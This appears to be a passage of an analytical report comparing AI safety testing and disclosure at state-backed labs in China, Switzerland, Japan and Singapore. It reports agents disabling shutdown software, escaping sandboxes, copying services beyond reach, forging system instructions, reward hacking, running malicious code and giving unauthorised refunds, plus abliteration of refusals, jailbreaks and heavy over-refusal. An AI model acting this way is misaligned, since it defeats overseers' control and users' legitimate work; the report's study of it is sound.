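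Liu and colleagues then trained two older Alibaba models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behavior. The average change of opinion fell by about 60% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one, with no loss of general ability.

Another experiment tested whether a few bad training examples can make a model dishonest in general. The team mixed wrong medical answers into otherwise good training data and tested four models on unrelated questions. Even when only 1% of the examples were wrong, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was dishonest roughly 30 percentage points more often. Removing bad examples helped a little, but the researchers considered it insufficient. The summary of this finding in the change log at the end of the report, "Data cleaning is effective", therefore greatly overstates the result.

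#### Agents that learn from experience

An agent that remembers what worked can learn the wrong lesson. For example, a customer service agent that notices it gets high ratings whenever it offers a refund may start offering refunds that nobody authorised. Liu and colleagues gave 11 models memories of this kind and tested them on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

In the customer service cases, GPT-5.2's responses went from all safe without the memories to all unsafe with them. Nine other models also got much worse in customer service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields. Each field had only about ten cases and another AI model judged the responses, so the exact percentages mean little, but a change from none to all is hard to dismiss. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but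 made no difference in customer service.

The team also tested whether agents would run malicious code they found online. Across 371 cases, the agents accepted it between 82% and 95% of the time. A reminder to treat outside code as unsafe reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 95% to 3%, but Doubao's only from 88% to 83%.

The researchers let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own instructions in response to what they read. When four models then used a set of these rewritten instructions, they fell for slightly fewer of 30 attempted tricks than before. The researchers attribute this to the many Moltbook posts about security. A forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect.

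#### Self-replication

In the new self-replication test, an agent had instructions to keep a service available on a cluster of computers while another program kept shutting down copies of the service. To succeed, the agent had to stop adding copies where the program was removing them and set up a separate service elsewhere.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B made copies of itself in 80% of runs but never moved them out of reach. Gemini 2.5 Flash made too many copies in 80% of runs and moved to safety in 20%. Liu and colleagues describe the successful moves as escapes, but the agents had been told to keep the service running, and copying it was a sensible way to do that. The experiment shows that some models could copy themselves in pursuit of an ordinary goal, but not that they wanted to survive.

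This test also used the models from the 2025 report, not the 13 newer ones, so by February 2026 most developers had already replaced the systems it covered.

The lab's website lists version 1.5 as the current one. Concordia AI and co-authors from Z.ai, a company that sells its models, have since written a separate framework for open-weight models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Labs without customers are therefore not the only ones that write risk frameworks.

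### A broader benchmark from Beijing

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's collection of tests covers more subjects but focuses less on frontier risk. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise existing tests, including Shanghai's, for concentrating on known dangers. Their collection has 20 categories and 94 subcategories, and they used it to test 22 models.

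Six of the benchmark's 20 categories cover content such as hate speech, false information and sexual material. Another eight cover particular uses of AI, including education, finance and government services. The remaining six cover autonomous agents, robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic risks such as loss of control. Most of the categories therefore concern problems that a regulator or business customer might already ask about.

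The models did much better on harmful content than on the newer risks. Some agents, for example, kept working on a task after a person told them to stop. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had years to train models on familiar kinds of harmful content, and that many safeguards still react to suspicious words rather than to what a request would achieve.

Claude models ranked as the safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT models close behind. The rankings changed considerably when the researchers repeated tests with five jailbreak methods. Llama models had looked safe when asked directly for harmful content, but under attack they produced it several times as often, and in some cases far more. Claude models held up well and occasionally did better under attack. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that its developer had tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version on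 several measures. This is some of the better evidence that improving a model's abilities can weaken its safeguards.

The institute exists to study safety, so testing other developers' models is its normal job, as it is for Britain's AI Security Institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops models, which raises a question that doesn't arise for an institute that only studies safety.

### Studying risk and managing it

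A carmaker could crash-test its competitors' cars and publish the results. The public would learn something useful, and the competitors might improve their designs. But the carmaker's own cars would be no safer until it tested those too and fixed the problems it found.

AI labs can both research risk and manage it. They research risk to learn what models can do. Risk management changes what a developer does with its own model. The developer tests the model before release and gives someone the power to delay the release if the results are bad. Research and management often use the same tests, so a long list of evaluations doesn't show which one a lab is doing.

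Shanghai AI Laboratory's two reports are research on risk, and neither includes InternLM among its models. The 2025 report covers 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Version 1.5 covers 13 models from four of those companies and from ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, xAI and Z.ai.

The lab also tested the models after their release. It chose from models that were available before its testing ended, on 10 July 2025 for the first report and 31 January 2026 for the second. A bad result could lead a developer to improve its next model, but it came too late to prevent the release of the tested one. The lab could not enforce its own zones either. It put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, which called for stronger safeguards and controlled access under its framework, but only the companies that owned those models could provide them.

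The lab may have had innocent reasons to leave out InternLM. It wanted to study the most capable models, and InternLM may not have been among them. A lab also has a conflict of interest when it ranks its own model against competitors, and it may prefer to report such tests when it releases the model. Still, the omission is consistent with the funder argument that a state-backed lab will study other developers' models more readily than its own. Readers can't tell from the reports whether a risk test has ever delayed or changed an InternLM release.

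### Investment or academic publishing

The work in Shanghai took a lot of skilled people's time. Xiaoyang Chen and 35 co-authors wrote the 97-page report of 2025, and 21 people wrote version 1.5 seven months later. If each of the 36 authors spent two months on the first report, it took six person-years of work. There is almost no commercial demand for research on some of the subjects. A bank might pay to stop an agent from giving unauthorised refunds, but it is unlikely to ask whether a model can copy itself across a cluster or hide its abilities from an examiner.

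The lab also published unflattering results about Chinese companies. About half of the 31 models it tested are Chinese, and DeepSeek-R1 performed best in the 2025 hacking challenges. A lab that only wanted to please officials could have concentrated on American models. The lab has also released its testing software for other developers to use for free, and it invented new tests. Judging by Hart and colleagues' model, a public manager would have little reason to invent them.

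Academic incentives may also explain much of this, since researchers get credit for papers, and a paper that ranks famous models attracts attention. Zhou's Tsinghua University faculty page lists the 2025 report among his publications and describes it as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions", without naming any. The experiment with wrong medical answers follows the design of an earlier paper, and three of that paper's six authors also worked on version 1.5. The report combines several research projects, so its contents depend partly on what its authors were already studying.

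The strongest evidence for this explanation is the lab's follow-up on biology and chemistry. In 2025 it couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it said the subject needed a deeper assessment. Someone responsible for managing the risk would probably have started there, but Version 1.5 has no new tests in that area. It does include a study of Moltbook, which had just become popular. There may be a good reason for the gap, since research on biological weapons needs specialists and is dangerous to publish in full. The lab could also have done the work and kept it private.

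Parts of the work were also fairly cheap. In 2025, the team ran most of the open-weight models on eight Nvidia A100 chips and used the largest models through their developers' paid online services. Some of the later experiments had only 25 or 40 cases. The contradiction about firewalls is a mistake that a lab would want to correct before basing a decision on the results.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has invested in frontier-risk research that a company would have had little commercial reason to fund. Academic rewards probably influenced which risks it chose, but most basic research depends on people who want to publish, and their ambition doesn't make the results less useful. The lab's reports don't establish that it applies the same scrutiny to its own models. Doing so would take relatively little extra work, because it already has the tests, software and trained staff.

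## State-backed labs outside China

Shanghai AI Laboratory's two risk reports covered 31 models, none of them the lab's own. This omission could be typical of state-backed labs, or it could have more to do with China. One way to find out is to look at Switzerland, Japan and Singapore, which each have a publicly funded lab that builds language models and does not depend on sales. Each lab published a technical report on a new model in September or October 2026.

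The comparison leaves out the main Emirati and Russian developers: the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi government body behind the Falcon models; G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company; and Sber, Russia's state-controlled bank. The institute and G42 both signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments. The comparison covers only research organisations that aren't trying to build the world's most powerful model, so it can't show how a more ambitious government outside China would behave.

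### What the labs are for and who pays

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, traces Switzerland's decision to start the Apertus project to the launch of Alps, a public supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. The project's leaders wanted Switzerland to keep control over a technology it may come to depend on, and to let institutions with less money reuse the project's parts. They also wanted a responsible alternative to companies that collect data with little regard for who owns it, though their idea of responsibility had more to do with the rights of data owners than with preventing disasters.

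However, *Apertus* (2025), the report on the project's first version, includes a charter of principles for aligning Swiss models. The charter's preamble bases them on the country's constitutional values and democratic traditions. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a training stage that pushes the smaller of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, towards answers that follow the charter. That model's score on a test of charter-following rose from 56.8 to 66.7. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, was not trained this way but still scored 72.2, so much of the score probably comes from size or earlier training.

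The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supports Apertus with a grant. It allocated 9 million chip-hours over the life of the 1.5 project (a chip-hour is one processor running for an hour).

Japan's National Institute of Informatics leads LLM-jp, a consortium of researchers who build Japanese models. The country's education and science ministry funds the institute's work under a programme for ensuring the transparency and reliability of generative AI, but the programme's title doesn't show that the institute would lose funding if it released an unreliable model.

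The Japanese researchers take transparency seriously enough to spend extra computing time on it. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* that outsiders must be able to reproduce every step of their work. They wanted to use a popular collection of educational web pages, but its makers had selected the pages with Meta's Llama model, whose licence might have restricted what the Japanese team could release. The team therefore repeated the selection with a more freely licensed Alibaba model, annotating 450,000 pages and then training a small classifier to sort 24.5 billion. The sorting took 128 chips about a day and a half, or roughly 4,600 chip-hours, and produced a collection very similar to the existing one.

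This kind of openness can help safety research because outsiders can study how particular training data leads to a particular fault, though there is no guarantee that anyone will. Liu and colleagues also put no restrictions on use in the model's licence, arguing that people who intend harm will ignore restrictions while honest users waste time working out what they may do. The Swiss team uses the same open licence but requires people to agree to an acceptable use policy before downloading Apertus.

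Singapore's National Research Foundation pays for SEA-LION through a national funding scheme for language models. AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, builds the models to serve Southeast Asian languages that leading models handle badly. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also has co-authors from Nanyang Technological University. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes telling safe requests from unsafe ones as vital because the model has to be ready for the general public, which is the same reason a company would give.

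### How the Swiss team tested its own model

Because users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, Xu and colleagues wanted to know what Apertus could do without them. They made "abliterated" copies of each version they were considering for release. To abliterate a model, researchers compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and remove it. The copy answers most requests the original would have refused and keeps most of its knowledge.

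Testers manually tested both the ordinary and the abliterated versions on the dangerous subjects. With the ordinary version, they played a malicious user who pretends to have an innocent interest and keeps the conversation going. They used English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They included Serbian because it has a different alphabet, relatively little training data and many speakers in Switzerland. The head of safety and security then recommended whether to release the model, and a single serious and likely danger was enough to block the release.

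The team also gave three outside organisations early access, including to the abliterated copies. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested for hacking risks. Spiez Laboratory, the federal government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, examined weapons risks. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. Few university projects could find weapons specialists so easily, an advantage of state backing that people tend to overlook when they argue about funding.

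For the weapons test, Xu and colleagues imagined a moderately skilled attacker trying to make a weapon at home with the model's help. The abliterated copies produced realistic-looking recipes, but none of the recipes they examined contained enough information to build the weapon or anything not already on the web. In the hacking test, Apertus was of limited use, far less than other common open-weight models, and struggled to produce output in the strict formats that automated attacks need.

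These results are reassuring but hard to check. The team keeps its criteria secret because they could help attackers, and it shares the full report of the manual tests only on request. It did not test whether the model could help make biological or nuclear weapons, on the grounds that a home attacker would lack the equipment or materials. Removing refusals also doesn't add knowledge, so the tests can't show what the model could do if trained on specialist chemistry.

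In Serbian, the model failed to warn users about harmful health advice and sometimes accepted a false claim that a private person had been sued. The team released it anyway, partly because it did better than other commonly used open-weight models. Comparing a model with those already in use is a reasonable way to judge the extra harm it might do, but it also means that a lab can release a faulty model as long as its competitors' models are worse.

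None of the manual tests concerned loss of control. The team checked its coverage against two standard lists of AI risks, from the US standards agency NIST and the industry group MLCommons, and neither has a category for loss of control. The team also left out a test of how people relate to AI systems, which falls within those lists, because it couldn't finish the work in time.

### What the scores add

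Xu and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, some direct and some in the form of jailbreaks. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with weapons or hacking, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model and developer | Complied with harmful requests | Answered hazardous questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
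| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1% | 56.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Allen Institute for AI (non-profit) | 21.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, Alibaba | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta | 39.2% | 57.1% |

The Alibaba model resisted harmful requests far better than either Swiss model. This fits the idea that companies have strong commercial and legal reasons to make models refuse, particularly in China. It also shows that a public charter and a careful release process aren't enough to make a model hard to misuse. The Swiss team says openly that it considers the model's limited abilities, rather than its alignment, the main protection against malicious use.

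Apertus 8B complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests but with 31.5% of human-written jailbreaks. It also became much too cautious with innocent users. On a set of difficult requests that sound harmful but mostly aren't, refusals rose from 3.6% early in the final training to 81.5% at the end. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the increase matters more than the exact figure. The model's caution therefore hindered innocent users while giving limited protection against determined attackers.

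Compared with version 1.0, both Apertus models complied with fewer harmful requests and got better at recognising hateful statements. However, on a multilingual toxicity test, the small model's rate of toxic text rose from 4.7% to 7.9% and the large model's from 3.7% to 7.0%.

The team also does some research with little immediate commercial return. It has started a public collection of interpretability studies on its models, including negative results. In one study, a tool for detecting made-up answers worked on Meta's Llama but failed on Apertus. Researchers traced the problem to signals that grew about a hundredfold in the deeper parts of the model, and the tool worked well after they corrected for this. The project also publishes copies of the model from different stages of training, so outsiders can look for when a fault first appears.

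### Safety tests in Asian languages

Singapore's tests mostly address weaker safety in Southeast Asian languages, a problem that English-language developers can easily overlook. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) compares the safety of ten models in English and in Southeast Asian languages. Eight gave safe answers less often in the regional languages. In scenarios that depended on local culture, the SEA-LION models did better than the models they were built from. Other AI models judged the answers, so judging errors could account for part of the gap between languages.

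Three of the benchmark's five authors also worked on the latest SEA-LION, so a public lab helped invent a safety test, which Hart and colleagues' model of ownership would not predict. This overlap also means the lab evaluates its models partly with a test its own staff helped design.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* reports safety scores from SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's general benchmark, which now includes SEA-SafeguardBench. SEA-SafeguardBench tests whether a model can recognise culturally inappropriate requests and answers, not whether it would refuse to help. SEA-HELM adjusts its scores so that random guessing earns about zero.

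| Language | Nvidia's original 120B model | SEA-LION-v4.8 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The average safety score rises from 28.5 to 40.2, but Tamil accounts for 80% of the gain, and the average of the other six languages rises only from 33.3 to 36.0. The model's score for understanding Tamil rose from 17.9 to 80.0 at the same time. A model that can't read Tamil can't recognise a dangerous request in it, so most of the apparent safety gain is probably a gain in language ability. Even if nobody intended it, this has the same effect as the safetywashing that Ren and colleagues describe. The declines in Filipino and Indonesian are smaller but more worrying, because they suggest that adapting a model can weaken safety behaviour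 it already had.

The original *SEA-HELM* (2025) paper warns that passing its safety tests is necessary but not sufficient for safe use. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports no test of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and none related to loss of control.

Japan had no safety dataset in its own language when the LLM-jp consortium began, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). The consortium built one, called AnswerCarefully, by collecting questions aimed at specific risks from its members and paid annotators. It used some of these questions to train its second model. Three people then rated the model's answers to 61 other questions on a five-point scale. The extra training reduced unsafe answers without harming ordinary performance. With only 61 questions, though, the results are imprecise. If a fifth of the answers were unsafe, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

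The public research institute RIKEN worked with the company Citadel AI on the first version of the dataset, and the National Institute of Informatics, also a public body, produced most of the second, according to *AnswerCarefully* (2025). Any Japanese developer can benefit from such a dataset. However, it is a content-safety test, and its 2024 results are weak evidence about LLM-jp-4, a much newer model.

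### Whether the models are too weak to test

These labs arguably don't need to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. If the world's best models can plan an attack and a small Swiss or Japanese model can't, testing the small one may waste the time of scarce specialists. The Apertus results support this view. Weapons experts and professional hackers examined the model and found little to worry about, as most people would have predicted.

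The size of the gap varies, though. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Apertus 70B was trained on about 17 trillion tokens across both versions, which took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ calculations. The EU presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The largest Apertus model is at about 70% of that threshold, and the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 is at about 6%. The number of training calculations is only a rough guide to ability, because a model trained on better data can be more capable with fewer calculations.

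A lab can also get a much more capable model without training one from scratch. AI Singapore started with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, and continued its training on 33.5 billion tokens of regional-language text, reasoning problems and code. It then trained the model on tasks, including multi-step work as an agent, using a larger Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters to correct the output token by token. Finally, the team merged the result with Nvidia's original model.

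According to the hardware figures in *SEA-LION-v4.8*, all this took about 8,700 chip-hours. The continued training of Apertus 70B took about 1.5 million on similar chips, excluding the much longer training of version 1.0. A small public lab can therefore release a strong model with less than 1% of the chip-hours the Swiss used to update theirs. The new model inherits whatever dangerous abilities the original had, along with whatever testing the original developer did or didn't do.

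One weakness of this reply is that the original model is already public, so someone who wants help with an attack can download Nvidia's version instead of Singapore's. The relevant risk is therefore what the adaptation adds, which is probably small for most dangerous tasks but could be larger for people who speak the regional languages. SEA-LION's overall score in Burmese is 31.4, compared with 5.0 for the original, so a Burmese speaker can now get help, harmful or otherwise, that Nvidia's model couldn't give in that language. A capable attacker could use a translation program with Nvidia's model, but a less capable one might not.

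The objection therefore justifies skipping the full set of tests that a leading company would run on a new model, but not skipping testing altogether. A lab could put the same dangerous questions to the model before and after adaptation and compare the answers. This would cost very little compared with training, and it would catch weakened refusals of the kind that the Filipino and Indonesian scores may reflect.

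### What explains the differences

| | Switzerland | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | Apertus 1.5 | LLM-jp-4 | SEA-LION-v4.8 |
| Main aims | National control, fair use of data, openness, alignment with a public charter | National capability, transparency, reproducibility | Better models for Southeast Asian languages |
| Main public funder | National supercomputing centre | Education and science ministry | National Research Foundation |
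| Safety tests | HarmBench: 26.5% and 29.1% compliance. WMDP: 53.5% and 56.7% correct. Manual tests in five languages | AnswerCarefully: 61 questions, on a 2024 model | SEA-HELM safety: average of 40.2 over seven languages for the larger model |
| Frontier-risk work | Tests of weapons and hacking, with outside experts. None on loss of control | None in AnswerCarefully | None reported |

Ownership can't explain much of the difference between these projects. All three belong to public universities or institutes and rely on public money, but one brought in weapons specialists before release and another reports no weapons tests.

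Differences in capability explain even less. SEA-LION-v4.8 120B is probably more capable than Apertus, at least as an agent, since its training covered agentic tasks and Apertus's didn't. If labs tested for danger in proportion to their models' capabilities, Singapore would have done more testing than Switzerland. Capability does help explain which tests the Swiss team left out, because the team thought some weapons tests mattered mainly for more advanced models.

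A lab's mandate helps explain its choice of tests. Labs meant to serve particular languages tested safety in those languages, and Japan and Singapore built new tests. But the Swiss mandate, which emphasises sovereignty, openness and respect for data owners much as the Japanese one does, doesn't obviously call for examining chemical weapons.

The differences between the labs fit best with their scientific culture, meaning what their researchers already study and consider good practice. Arthur Wuhrmann, who contributed to Apertus, is the lead author of the test the Swiss team used to check whether models would assist sexual abuse. The test draws on Swiss Supreme Court cases. Andrei Kucharavy, an adviser to the project, co-wrote research that informed the propaganda test. The Swiss team treated an open-weight release as a security problem because some of its members work on security. Singapore's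 benchmark came from a programme with strong expertise in regional languages, and its safety tests concern language and culture. The same was partly true of Shanghai's second report.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three labs. A lab's mandate and culture are also hard to separate, since a lab meant to serve regional languages will hire linguists. If the Swiss project had lacked one or two of its security researchers, the comparison might have looked quite different.

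The Swiss and Singaporean labs both publish safety results for their own latest models, including poor results, so state backing doesn't force a lab to leave out its own model. Neither Apertus nor SEA-LION comes with tests for deception or self-replication like those at Shanghai AI Laboratory. State funding alone didn't lead the Swiss or Singaporean researchers to study loss of control, so Shanghai's interest in it must have some other source, such as its leadership, its researchers or its position in a country that competes to build the most advanced models.

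## What state-backed labs publish about their own models

A safety disclosure is a published safety test result for a named model, which prospective users and regulators can check, repeat and compare with others. The Swiss and Singaporean labs publish such results for their latest models. China's leading private companies do so for about one release in 28. That figure excludes China's state-backed labs, but it is the natural one to compare them with.

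### What counts as a disclosure

A lab would be making a safety disclosure if it reported, for example, that its new model complied with 12% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Readers could compare that figure with the ones for Apertus. A paper on how to detect lying in AI models is not a safety disclosure, even if the research is excellent, because it doesn't tell readers whether the lab's new model lies. Releasing the model's weights isn't one either, because outsiders still have to find the time, money and computers to run their own tests. Announcing that the model went through strict safety testing also doesn't count, because nobody can prove the claim wrong without a named test or a score.

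DeepSeek makes a typical claim of testing in its public description of how it trains its models. The company says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems to manage risk, but readers can't connect any of this to a particular model.

### SemiAnalysis's review

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted disclosures by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The review covers models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

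| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| With a safety result tied to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Reuters did not explain the remaining 13 releases, which may have had results that the researchers couldn't match to a model.

The researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded when each became public and on what terms, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. They then searched model cards (short documents describing a model), release notes and technical reports. They counted a result only if it was a number or a substantive finding on topics such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

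Of the 31 results, 22 appeared only after launch. That is late for an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded it can keep it even if the tests find problems.

The percentage puts companies that release many versions of a model at a disadvantage, because SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its smaller versions. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest scores 12.5%, while a company that releases only the largest size and publishes the same tests scores 100%. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety. Even if each of the 31 results covered five releases, more than four fifths of the 857 releases would have no published results.

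In another respect, the count is generous, because a single toxicity score is enough to qualify. Using a stricter standard, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

A model with no published safety results may still have been tested. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies have to submit test results to regulators, mostly on political and social content. Chinese officials may therefore hold safety results for many of the 813 releases, though probably few on frontier risk.

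The review also gives no figures for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but SemiAnalysis's numbers don't show how they would score across every model they have released. The totals combine almost six years, which could obscure a recent improvement.

### The labs outside the count

None of the nine companies is a government institute, so their 3.6% figure can't be used as an estimate for Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It also doesn't show whether the technical reports for those labs' flagship models contain safety results.

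A state-backed lab would not have to publish much to stand out from the companies. If it published results for one in ten of its releases, it would disclose almost three times as often as they do. Comparing only flagship models would be fairer, though, because a research institute may release fewer minor versions than Alibaba does.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's two risk reports wouldn't help its score, since none of the 31 models in them is its own. But they show that the lab already has hacking tests. If a report on one of its Intern models had no hacking results, it would be more likely that the lab chose not to run the tests or not to publish the results than that it had no tests, whereas a small company with no published results may never have built one.

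Among models from labs outside China, Apertus 1.5 clearly meets the same definition because of its HarmBench results. SEA-LION is a borderline case because its safety score doesn't measure refusals. The Japanese consortium's 2024 ratings would count for the model it rated, but not for LLM-jp-4.

### Why a lab would publish

Academic credit probably helped motivate Shanghai's risk reports. It also gives researchers a reason to disclose more, especially at institutes and universities, where a publication record may matter more than a successful product. Publishing in a scientific journal adds pressure that publishing on a company's website doesn't, because referees can hold up a paper until the researchers answer their questions. But referees see only the models that developers write papers about, often months after release.

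Foreign users give some labs another reason to publish safety results. A European company considering a Chinese model can't see what the developer filed with Chinese regulators, so only public results can reassure it. Z.ai and DeepSeek have many users abroad. A state-backed lab whose users are mainly domestic researchers has less to gain from publishing.

Developers can use a model's dangerous capabilities to promote it. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 model on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, nobody had independently verified the results.

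These scores measure a dangerous capability in a named model and came out at launch, so they appear to meet SemiAnalysis's definition. They also showed security companies how useful the product would be. A high score for knowledge of biological weapons would impress few customers, which may partly explain why hacking results are easier to find.

### Why a lab would keep quiet

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with a public ledger of software flaws that its systems had found. The ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that Z.ai later removed the ledger from its website. The company now says on the site that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

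Accounts differ on what the ledger contained. Colville writes that Z.ai claimed the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. But My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that only 53 of the findings were public at launch, while Z.ai kept the others under embargo and notified the affected projects. Both accounts can be true if the ledger described the 53 and recorded only the status of the rest.

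The ledger showed what GLM-5.3 could do to real software, which a benchmark score can't, though it wasn't a safety test of the model. If the findings go into a state database among thousands of others, outsiders may no longer know which ones a Z.ai model found. Colville takes the ledger's removal as a sign that companies can disclose only through channels the government controls, since Chinese rules dictate how they publish vulnerabilities. Z.ai may also have removed it for security, because attackers can use a list of unrepaired flaws.

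In practice, disclosure of serious incidents is similarly restricted. Under measures that China adopted in 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, but the public there may have other ways to find out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face told the public before OpenAI did. Colville thinks this is less likely in China, where the victim would also be reporting to the authorities, and where information about emergencies has become scarcer under Xi Jinping.

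State control of incident reports affects both private and state-backed labs, but state-backed labs also have reason to hide failures that would embarrass the ministry funding them. A private company has some reason to disclose a failure, since its customers and investors might learn of it anyway and blame the company for hiding it.

Labs that fear embarrassment usually still disclose some problems. Colville read the technical papers that Chinese labs published in 2026 and found that all of the labs, like their American counterparts, were struggling with reward hacking. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported that agents had used whatever internet access they had during training or testing to look for answers, including on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Moonshot admitted that early versions of its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems, but it didn't mention that the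 model had looked for answers outside its sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain it. MiniMax wrote openly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but didn't mention sandboxes.

Labs can more easily publish a bad result about their own model when a competitor's result is worse. In September 2026, Alibaba researchers compared their company's Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. They reported that Qwen3.8 sometimes tried to leave its sandbox to find answers, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to do so. They didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

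None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or attacking another organisation's systems, and Colville knows of no outside tester who has found such a case. This is only mildly reassuring, because a lab would have little reason to report such an incident in a technical paper.

### DeepSeek before and after state investment

The state owned no part of DeepSeek until mid-2026, and state investors now hold about 5%. If state money affects how much a company discloses, DeepSeek's disclosures before and after the investment might show it.

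DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed paper about it in Nature that September, eight months after people could first download the model. Tse and colleagues, the Concordia AI and Z.ai researchers who wrote the framework for open-weight models, cite the paper's warnings that a reasoning model still open to jailbreaks can make misuse more practical and that further training can weaken its protections. They also describe peer review as a good way to document a model, and give the R1 paper as an example.

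DeepSeek also reported in its papers that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project then tried a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, and got instructions for making explosives, drugs and biological agents within about five minutes. They judged the instructions accurate, but the Apertus tests showed that a realistic-looking recipe may not be usable.

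The claim about the risk control system matters less for people who run the model themselves. If the system consists of filters around DeepSeek's own service, as such systems usually do, it doesn't come with the weights. The figure without the filters then applies to a downloaded copy. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing that figure.

Three months after the Nature paper, DeepSeek released V3.2 with a system card that didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for this but acknowledged that it might have run tests without publishing the results. The newsletter added that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that a developer needs to test each model to notice when one is.

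In Colville's judgement, DeepSeek had by 2026 become the most open of the Chinese labs about what its agents did. It disclosed that a model had reached GitHub through other channels after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Outsiders can learn more about loss of control from these disclosures than from a toxicity score, although they describe events in training or testing rather than results on a standard test.

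DeepSeek was therefore open about some risks in September 2025, silent about risks in December and unusually candid the next year. State investment can't explain the first two, because DeepSeek had no state investors yet, and the national AI fund's 0.28% stake in mid-2026 is unlikely to explain the third. DeepSeek's disclosures seem to depend more on who writes each document and for which readers. A paper in a scientific journal included more safety material than the model card for a routine release.

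In October 2026, Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 on 34 evaluations of whether an agent would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. The model behaved better than earlier versions in areas including blackmail scenarios, according to Geo News (2026).

When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

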